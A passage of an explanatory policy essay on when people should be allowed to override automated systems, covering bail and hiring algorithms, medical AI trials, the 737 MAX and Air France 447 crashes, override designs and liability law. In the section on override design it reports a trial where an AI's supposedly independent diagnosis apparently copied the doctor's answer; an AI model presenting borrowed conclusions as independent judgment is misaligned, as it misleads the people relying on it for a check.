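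These results suggest that the court could reduce misconduct by taking the right to override away from most of its judges, though taking it away from all of them would lose the contribution of the best. The court would need a long record of decisions to identify the best judges, because their backgrounds and experience were similar to the others', apart from being less likely to have worked in law enforcement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats the evidence on what makes some judges better as only suggestive, because there were so few judges. The judges also generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Judges who had time to question defendants might make better overrides.

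A recommendation can affect decisions even when judges are free to reject it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation makes a decision less risky for the judge who follows it. Public pressure can also affect deference. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they stood for re-election, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

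### Managers who hire against a test

Employers have had a similar experience with job tests. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone rated lower than an available applicant who was not hired. They had data on 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began.

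Workers stayed longer after the firms introduced the test, but managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6–7% less time in the job. In this line of work, half of the people who left did so within 99 days. The managers might have been choosing people who were more productive while they stayed, but data from the firms that measured output showed no sign of this.

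The researchers had no data on job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. They therefore looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than red applicants hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The study suggests that many exceptions were mistakes, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because it did not randomly assign managers more or less discretion.

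### Child welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool sometimes showed hotline staff the wrong risk score because database queries wrongly returned zeros. This fault made it possible to study how staff responded to incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done, using records of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

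Staff often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to offer services, compared with 15% in the second, so staff seem to have noticed real problems.

Staff were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly applied its strongest flag, which meant they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that flag. Some of these investigations may have been justified for other reasons, but the fault probably also led staff to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone.

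De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could see the original records, which did not contain the fault, and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Staff who had always worked with a score might do worse. The study is good evidence that people can correct a machine's errors when they have separate information. It doesn't show how many correct scores staff overrode, so it can't establish whether overrides did more good than harm.

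### People and AI compared with AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of the systems they examined, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. They expressed the differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Average difference |
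|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments illustrates the last two rows. AI alone was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

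These experiments mostly predate today's AI models, but newer medical trials have found a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a second trial, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but more slowly than doctors without it, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

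In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how doctors and AI work together by instructing GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out disagreements. The 70 doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors using it. The second opinion improved doctors' decisions about diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but made them worse in 12.

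*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in enough detail to apply the override condition. 46 dermatology doctors answered 736 questions in total, then saw an AI assistant's answers and the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the trial's counts imply that the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time. The doctors' final answers corrected 31 of the assistant's 92 errors and were wrong in 67 of the 644 cases it got right. Giving doctors the final say therefore helps only if the errors they correct are, on average, more than about twice as harmful as the errors they introduce.

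Citations made the assistant's wrong answers more persuasive. When doctors started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one, the doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

But AI isn't better than doctors at every medical task. In *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial of reports on nerve and muscle tests, AI alone scored 0.70, while doctors scored 0.94 with or without its help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between AI alone and doctors using it, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either.

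Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who correct it will probably make care worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Two of the four have financial interests in medical AI, and all four acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases.

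Experiments of this kind generally measure accuracy without giving extra weight to the mistakes that would hurt patients most. They help estimate how many errors people correct and how many good decisions they spoil, but provide little evidence of how the benefit of the corrections compares with the harm of the spoiled decisions. If doctors caught most of an AI's rare but deadly errors, their overrides could save lives even while lowering average accuracy.

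### Regulating the person and the machine together

Some of the harm from overrides comes from how lawmakers add people to automated systems. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they worry that an algorithm lacks judgment, add a person, and expect the strengths of both without considering the problems the combination creates. For example, a reviewer with two minutes per case may lack both the machine's consistency and the understanding of someone who has read the whole file.

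The three law professors want lawmakers to regulate the person and machine as one system, starting by stating what the person is there to do. The person might be there to correct errors, but might also be there to take over in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, bear responsibility, slow the process down or preserve somebody's job. The professors take no side on whether people or machines should make any particular decision.

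The override condition measures only how well people correct errors, so a person who fails it may still be useful for another purpose, though that purpose may require different powers. For example, a benefits agency that wants claimants to feel listened to could have an official hear them and correct the facts in their file, without letting the official override the computer's result.

Crootof and colleagues cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of successful regulation, and draw lessons from them about the design of the technology, its users and the organisation around them. After Three Mile Island, for instance, American regulators told operators exactly when they could stop the emergency cooling pumps, which helped more than a general right to intervene would have. This approach requires expertise that some institutions probably lack. A nuclear regulator can study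 how operators read their instruments, but a small town buying software to screen benefit claims probably can't.

### Ways to design an override

Lawmakers have more choices than allowing every override or none:

| Design | When a person may override | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | For any reason | Bail judges who receive recommendations | Allows every correction | Allows every mistake too |
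| Reasoned | After recording a reason | Kentucky's bail law | Discourages careless overrides and leaves a record | Reasons can become routine |
| One-way | In one direction only | Spanish police raising a risk level | Guards against the more harmful error | Errors in the other direction stand |
| Delayed | After a set time or once the automatic action ends | American train drivers releasing the brakes after a stop | Prevents hasty overrides | Too late if the automatic action is itself dangerous |
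| Second-person approval | If someone else agrees | Dismissing a high-risk report in Allegheny County | Can stop one person's mistake | Slow, and both people may rely on the same wrong information |
| Emergency only | If following the rule would be dangerous | Reactor crews departing from their licence | Keeps overrides rare | Someone must recognise the emergency |

Requiring a second person to approve overrides helps if that person blocks bad overrides more often than good ones. In the earlier example, people corrected 50 machine errors and spoiled 198 good decisions. If supervisors rejected 75% of the bad overrides and 20% of the good ones, 40 corrections and about 50 spoiled decisions would remain. The right to override would still do slightly more harm than good if all mistakes were equally harmful, but it would help if a machine's error were at least 1.25 times as harmful as a spoiled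 decision.

A right to override in only one direction can produce much better results than a right to override in both, even though it doesn't improve anyone's judgment. Suppose that underestimating a danger does 10 units of harm and overestimating it does 1, and that overrides correct 50 decisions and spoil 198, with each group split equally between raising and lowering the risk level. Raising the level then prevents 250 units of harm by correcting 25 underestimates and causes 99 by creating 99 overestimates. Lowering it prevents 25 units and causes 990. Allowing both adds a net 814 units of harm, while allowing people only to raise the level prevents a net 151.

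Requiring reasons for an override may have little effect by itself. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommended default, yet they departed from it about two-thirds of the time. The timing of a reminder about responsibility may matter more. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu gave 96 doctors in China ten written cases, followed by advice from GPT-5.2. Doctors in the control group were right 59% of the time. Telling doctors they had "full responsibility" made almost no difference. Accuracy was 50% among doctors told that responsibility was shared equally, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. It was 72% among doctors who were reminded of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. Each group had only 24 doctors, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

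Any of these designs works better if the person and the machine form their opinions separately. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had apparently copied from the doctor's answer, so its agreement was weak evidence that the doctor was right. An organisation could avoid this by recording both opinions before showing either to the other. If it later learned which opinion was correct, it could also use those records to estimate how many of the machine's errors its staff correct and how many of the machine's good decisions they spoil.

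## When the automation is wrong or hands control back

A right to override a machine is useful only if the person can recognise the problem and still has time to act. The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had to counteract software that was acting on false data, and everyone on board died. On an Air France airliner, the autopilot switched itself off and left the crew to fly by hand in conditions they had never practised. None of these pilots had a legal duty to defer to the automation, but a law that imposes one has to cover both kinds of failure.

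### How MCAS overpowered its pilots

Boeing added flight control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to the 737 MAX because of the plane's larger engines. The engines sit higher and further forward than on the previous model, and in some unusual manoeuvres they made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

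MCAS pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a certain limit. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the aircraft stalls, meaning the wing loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure this angle, but the original MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even when the actual angle was safe.

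Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches also reset MCAS, as the FAA (2020) explained in its review of the aircraft. If the sensor still read too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later, by a fixed amount regardless of how far it had already moved. If each movement was 2.5 degrees and the pilots reversed only 1.5 degrees, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of position after four rounds. Eventually, pulling back on the column would no longer hold the nose up.

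Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's left angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few.

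Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand until they landed. A deference rule that forbade pilots to disable MCAS would have prohibited the action that saved that flight.

Indonesian investigators found that the flight manual and crew training contained no information about the MCAS software (FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). A congressional investigation found that Boeing had obtained the FAA's approval in 2016 to remove MCAS from the crew manual. An alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on 80% of the fleet, because it depended on an optional display (Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design,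 report says*).

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revised emergency procedure that described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 gave a reading 59 degrees higher than the right one. The flight data suggest that the crew used the cutout switches, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports the investigation's conclusion that, without a suitable procedure or training, the crew could not have recovered.

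In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a false sensor reading, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) states that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines.

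### What the FAA required afterwards

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made several changes.

| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS ignores a sensor that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS acted repeatedly | It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high |
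| Repeated movements could overpower the pilots | It must stop while the control column still gives them enough control |
| Most aircraft had no working alert for a sensor disagreement | The alert is standard |
| Pilots did not know about MCAS or how to respond | Pilots receive special training and have eight new or revised procedures |

With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right, so it has to stop using both. (If one of the four channels that protect a reactor is faulty, the other three can outvote it.) Turning MCAS off is acceptable because tests showed the aircraft's behaviour in a stall met the rules with or without it.

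The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Pilots can still override MCAS at any time, according to Boeing's *737 Updates*, but the FAA no longer lets Boeing rely on a fast override to make the design safe.

### The loss of Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes what happened, with times in UTC:

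- At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected at 35,000 feet, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and their readings no longer agreed. The flight computers also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.
- Over the next few seconds, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other co-pilot said they had lost the speed readings and told him several times to descend, but he did not correct the climb enough.
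- At 2:10:51, a stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds. The co-pilot at the controls applied full power but kept pulling the nose up.
- At about 2:11:42, the captain returned. The aircraft was now falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.
- At 2:14:28, the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

One speed display was correct again 29 seconds after the original fault began, and all of them were correct within about a minute. If the crew had held a suitable nose angle and engine power until then, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed advised, the aircraft would probably have flown on normally. But neither co-pilot had practised that procedure, or any flying by hand, at high altitude.

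The design of the stall warning made things worse. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, and the BEA thinks the crew never understood that the plane was stalling.

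Airbus had rated a loss of airspeed readings as "major", the same level that Boeing later gave to an unintended MCAS activation. Both ratings assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond correctly. The BEA noted that a surprised crew may lose control of the flight path and the ability to diagnose the problem at the same time, and so be unable to find the right procedure.

### The 2026 verdict

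On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France guilty of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash and fined each company €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026).

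The appeal court decided that the companies' negligence had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. In Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), it listed four faults by Airbus:

- The cockpit did not display a message explaining the cause of the failure.
- Airbus had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had underrated the danger, which kept the European regulator from ordering corrective action.
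- It had been slow to inform airlines about earlier incidents.

The court also found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and had not learned enough from similar incidents its crews had reported in 2008 and 2009. It rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

The finding on training is the most convincing, because the BEA also identified the lack of high-altitude practice as a factor. The missing message is a weaker explanation, because one of the co-pilots said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the crew still didn't turn to the procedure. Airbus also doesn't bear all the blame for underrating the danger, since the BEA found that the European regulator had confirmed the rating and decided not to make new probes compulsory.

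Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, the Court of Cassation. Airbus pointed out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the verdict contradicted the 2023 acquittal and a 2019 decision by investigating judges to dismiss the case. Air France noted that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports a lawyer's view that there could be another full trial.

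### How skills fade

The more reliable a machine becomes, the less practice people get at taking over from it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Suppose an autopilot unexpectedly hands back control once every 100,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would experience this on average once in 125 years. An airline that flies a million hours a year would see it about ten times a year, so it would have to prepare all its pilots for something most of them would never face.

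Pilots may keep the physical skill of flying longer than the mental skills that go with it. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and tracking their position without a map display. Flight 447 was roughly similar, in that the crew's lack of understanding contributed at least as much to the crash as their handling of the aircraft.

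In medicine, the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured doctors' skills without AI after they had got used to working with it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

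The fall was unlikely to be due to chance, but the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it. Even if AI caused the whole fall, it might still help patients overall. If AI adds 6 percentage points when it is on and takes away 6 when it is off, it does more good than harm if doctors use it in more than half of procedures. If it adds 12, they need to use it in more than a third. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies in everyday practice have cast doubt on the gains found in earlier randomised trials.

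People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The experiment covered only a short period of learning, but it suggests that a profession could slowly run out of people able to check the machine, even if its older members kept their skills.

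### How long people need to take over

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control of an automated car in a simulator. There was no emergency, and the drivers could take over when they felt ready. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, and usually longer if they had been reading. Under a rule based on the average time, some drivers would therefore have to take over long before they were ready.

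After taking the wheel, the driver also has to work out what is happening and decide what to do. On Flight 447, the co-pilot took the controls almost immediately but misjudged the situation, which led to the continuous stall warning 46 seconds later. Takeover times measured in a simulator are probably shorter than a surprised person would need, because participants expect a request sooner or later.

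### Keeping people ready or doing without them

Aviation regulators have mostly responded by pushing for more pilot practice. Since 2013 the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Under a rule that took full effect in 2019, American airlines must also train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA estimated that the wider package of training changes would cost $274 million to $354 million and bring benefits of $689 million.

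Similar practice would be harder to arrange in medicine. Pilots can practice in a simulator, but a doctor who performs colonoscopies without AI to keep up the skill may miss growths in real patients that the AI would have found. A hospital would have to weigh that harm against the harm patients would suffer during an outage if its doctors had lost that skill.

The alternative is a machine that can reach a safe state by itself. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in motorway lanes, combines the two approaches. The car normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over. If the driver does not respond, it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. The automatic stop protects a driver who has fallen asleep, but not one who takes the wheel in time and then misjudges the traffic.

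Stopping is not always safe either, especially if many machines do it at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat the dark junctions as four-way stops, but many first sent the company's staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that cars waited in the road and blocked traffic.

An airliner at 35,000 feet cannot stop, and a reactor that has shut down still needs cooling. In such cases, the safe state has to be a simpler way of continuing to operate. On Flight 447, an automatic mode that held the nose angle and engine power steady for a minute might have been enough to prevent the crash, because the speed readings returned within that time. If engineers cannot build such a mode, a law that bars people from doing the job in normal conditions must also fund regular practice for them. Otherwise, they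 will have to take over in an emergency without the experience they would have gained from doing the job.

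## Who is liable when a person obeys or overrides the machine

If a person takes over from a failing machine and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide whether the person, the employer or the manufacturer pays. The prospect of paying also affects whether people obey the machine.

Liability usually depends on negligence law and product liability law. Under negligence law, people who cause harm by failing to take reasonable care must pay for it, and employers generally pay for mistakes their staff make at work. Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays if a defect in its product causes harm. A defect can be a departure from the product's intended design, an unreasonably dangerous design, or inadequate instructions or warnings.

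### The four situations

| | The machine was right | The machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person obeyed** | Usually no harm, so nobody pays | The manufacturer, if the product was defective; the person or employer, if the error was obvious |
| **The person overrode** | The person or employer; the manufacturer too, if its instructions were unclear | Usually no harm, so nobody pays |

Obeying a machine that is right seldom leads to a lawsuit. Someone may still get hurt, as when an airliner climbs sharply on a resolution advisory (RA) to avoid a collision and a passenger falls in the aisle. But a reasonable pilot follows an RA, so the pilot has a good defence, and the law gives people in this position no reason to hesitate.

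A person who overrides a machine that is wrong may prevent a disaster but gets no legal reward. On the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight, the captain disconnected the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down, and the plane landed safely. No court had to consider that decision, because nobody sues over an accident that didn't happen. As a result, courts see many bad overrides but almost no good ones.

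When a person obeys a machine that is wrong, the victim will usually seek compensation from the manufacturer, but an error doesn't prove that the machine was defective. A diagnostic system that is right 95% of the time will misdiagnose one patient in 20 while working as designed. The person who obeyed is normally liable only if a reasonable person would have noticed the mistake, so the victim may recover nothing from either. That standard encourages people to obey any instruction that looks plausible.

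A person is most exposed to liability when they override a machine that is right, because the victim can point to a recorded instruction that would have prevented the harm if followed. The person's best defence is often that the manual or training didn't make clear that the machine took priority, which shifts some of the blame to the manufacturer or employer. A law requiring deference to the machine weakens that defence, and in many courts breaking a safety law is itself strong evidence of negligence.

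Suppose that people care only about what they might have to pay. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong, A the expected payment for obeying a wrong machine, and B the expected payment for overriding a right one. They will obey if:

p × A < (1 − p) × B

Suppose the liability for wrongly overriding the machine is four times the liability for wrongly obeying it. People who want to minimize their expected liability will obey unless they are more than 80% sure that the machine is wrong. If the two mistakes do equal harm, they ought to override it once they are more than 50% sure. Between 50% and 80%, they lower their expected liability by making the choice that is more likely to hurt someone. Making the liability for wrongly obeying much larger than the liability for wrongly overriding would instead lead people to override machines that are probably right.

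### The Überlingen judgments

In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, the Boeing 757's crew obeyed their collision-avoidance system's instruction to descend, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of their own system's instruction to climb. Courts in three countries later assigned responsibility to almost every party involved except the two crews.

Germany had let Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, direct aircraft over part of southern Germany, and the Tupolev's operator, Bashkirian Airlines, sued Germany for €2.6 million. In the first ruling, in July 2006, a court in Constance held Germany responsible for Skyguide's mistakes because Germany had never validly transferred this task, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). Germany appealed, and the two sides settled before the higher court ruled.

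In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted three Skyguide managers and the leader of the maintenance project under way that night. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) records that the managers received suspended one-year prison sentences and the project leader a suspended fine. The court acquitted four others, including the controller who had been on a break, partly because leaving one person in charge was common practice when traffic was light. Prosecutors didn't charge the head of Skyguide, on the grounds that he was unaware of how the control room operated and not directly responsible. That reasoning is fair to an individual, but it also gives executives a reason not to learn how their control rooms operate.

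The families of 30 victims also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of the TCAS equipment. The case moved from the United States to Barcelona, where the Tupolev had been heading, but under an international convention the Spanish courts applied the law of each company's home state. *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2015) lists the three defects the families alleged: TCAS failed to reverse its RAs when both aircraft were descending, its software was badly designed for that situation, and the pilot's guide did not make clear that an RA takes priority over a controller's instructions.

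| Court | Missing reversal | Software design | Pilot's guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona trial court, 2010 | Not proved | Not proved | Defective | About $10.5 million |
| Barcelona appeal court, 2012 | Defective | Defective | Defective | Makers solely liable, $66.5 million |
| Supreme Court, 2015 | Defective | Makers excused | Defective | Air traffic control also a cause, ACSS's payments halved |

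The trial court put 60% of the blame on air traffic control, 20% on the Tupolev's pilot and 20% on the manufacturers, whose guide had contributed to the pilot's mistake. The appeal court instead reasoned that TCAS exists to save the aircraft after people have made mistakes, so a working reversal would have prevented the collision whatever the controller had done. Based on the totals in *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), the appeal court's award averaged about $2.2 million for each of the 30 victims, compared with about $350,000 at the trial.

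In a later ruling, *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) rejected the manufacturers' argument that TCAS had created no danger and had merely been useless against a danger that other people created. A safety device such as an airbag or a seat belt is defective if a fault stops it from protecting people, even if something else causes the crash. Without this principle, the makers of protective equipment would have little to fear when it failed to work.

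The Tribunal Supremo also accepted that the Tupolev's crew were not at fault. The controller had sounded confident and had told them the wrong position for the other aircraft, which made it seem that he could see another aircraft that TCAS could not. The manufacturers' guide had shaped the airline's flight manual, and neither made it clear enough that an RA takes priority. The court inferred from common experience that a better warning would have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but EUROCONTROL's radar recordings show that many crews still respond too weakly or too late, even though the rule is now explicit.

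However, the court decided that Skyguide's air traffic control had been about as much to blame as the equipment, since either could have prevented the collision. It first divided the compensation between the two equipment companies. It then applied the law of the state where each had its headquarters, so their payments differed for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Under Arizona law, ACSS owed only half of its part, because Skyguide shared the blame. Under New Jersey law, Honeywell owed all of its part, because Skyguide was not a defendant in the case. For every $100 of loss divided equally between them, Honeywell would pay $50 and ACSS $25.

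The families brought separate cases against Skyguide and the airline. Their law firm, Podhurst Orseck, reported in *Attorney recovers in three cases for crash victims* (2010) that the Skyguide case brought about $130,000 per victim. It also reported a verdict of about $20,000 against the airline, which both sides had appealed. Dividing responsibility produced a fuller account of the accident, but the families needed several lawsuits and more than twelve years to get it.

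### Whether following a mandate protects the manufacturer

The Tribunal Supremo excused the software design because the manufacturers had no choice about it. American aviation rules specified the algorithms, and equipment from different companies had to coordinate. Engineers had been studying a better reversal rule since 2000, but regulators did not approve a final version until 2009. A manufacturer that installed it early would have been selling unapproved equipment. The companies remained liable for the missing reversal because the lower court had found that TCAS should have reversed its resolution advisories even under the approved design.

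Many safety standards set only a minimum, which companies can usually exceed. The leading American case on whether state law can require more than a federal standard is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree, and she argued that the car was defective because it had no driver's airbag. The federal standard required carmakers to fit automatic restraints, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, to only some of their new cars. The US Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four because regulators had deliberately chosen to phase in a mixture of devices, and a state-law duty to fit airbags would have frustrated that plan.

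Even after *Geier*, a carmaker that meets a federal standard can be liable under ordinary state law, as the federal vehicle safety law provides. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over a rear seat that had only a lap belt, although the standard permitted that design. Regulators had left carmakers that choice mainly because of cost, not as an important part of a safety plan. A company whose automatic emergency braking passes the federal tests could therefore probably still be sued if the car brakes for shadows.

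The more precisely a law specifies a machine's design, the stronger the case for excusing its maker. Someone else should then be responsible for the design, but in the United States victims may have no one to sue. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that victims could not sue the government over how the FAA had certified aircraft, because Congress had kept the government immune from suits over such policy judgments. If lawmakers require people to obey a machine and also dictate its design, they may need to provide compensation themselves.

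### Statutes that settle liability in advance

Congress paired a mandate with a liability rule as early as 1893. At the time, American railway workers often stopped freight trains by climbing along the roofs and turning a brake wheel on each car. They also stood between cars to couple them, and many lost fingers or hands, or died. Courts usually held that a worker who knew about a danger and kept the job had accepted the risk, so the railway owed nothing.

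The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railways to use automatic couplers and to fit power brakes to locomotives and to enough cars in each train for the driver to control its speed without help from brakemen. If a railway broke these rules, it could no longer argue that an injured worker had assumed the risk by staying in the job. It could still blame the worker's own carelessness until Congress removed that defence in such cases in 1908. The Act required equipment but did not require drivers to defer to it, since they still decided when to brake. When missing equipment led to an injury, the Act shifted the loss from the worker to the railway, which could have bought the equipment.

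Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car, called the user-in-charge, does not commit an offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. The company responsible for the self-driving system answers to the regulator instead. The user's immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. Users must also be fit to drive, so they cannot be drunk even while the car is driving itself.

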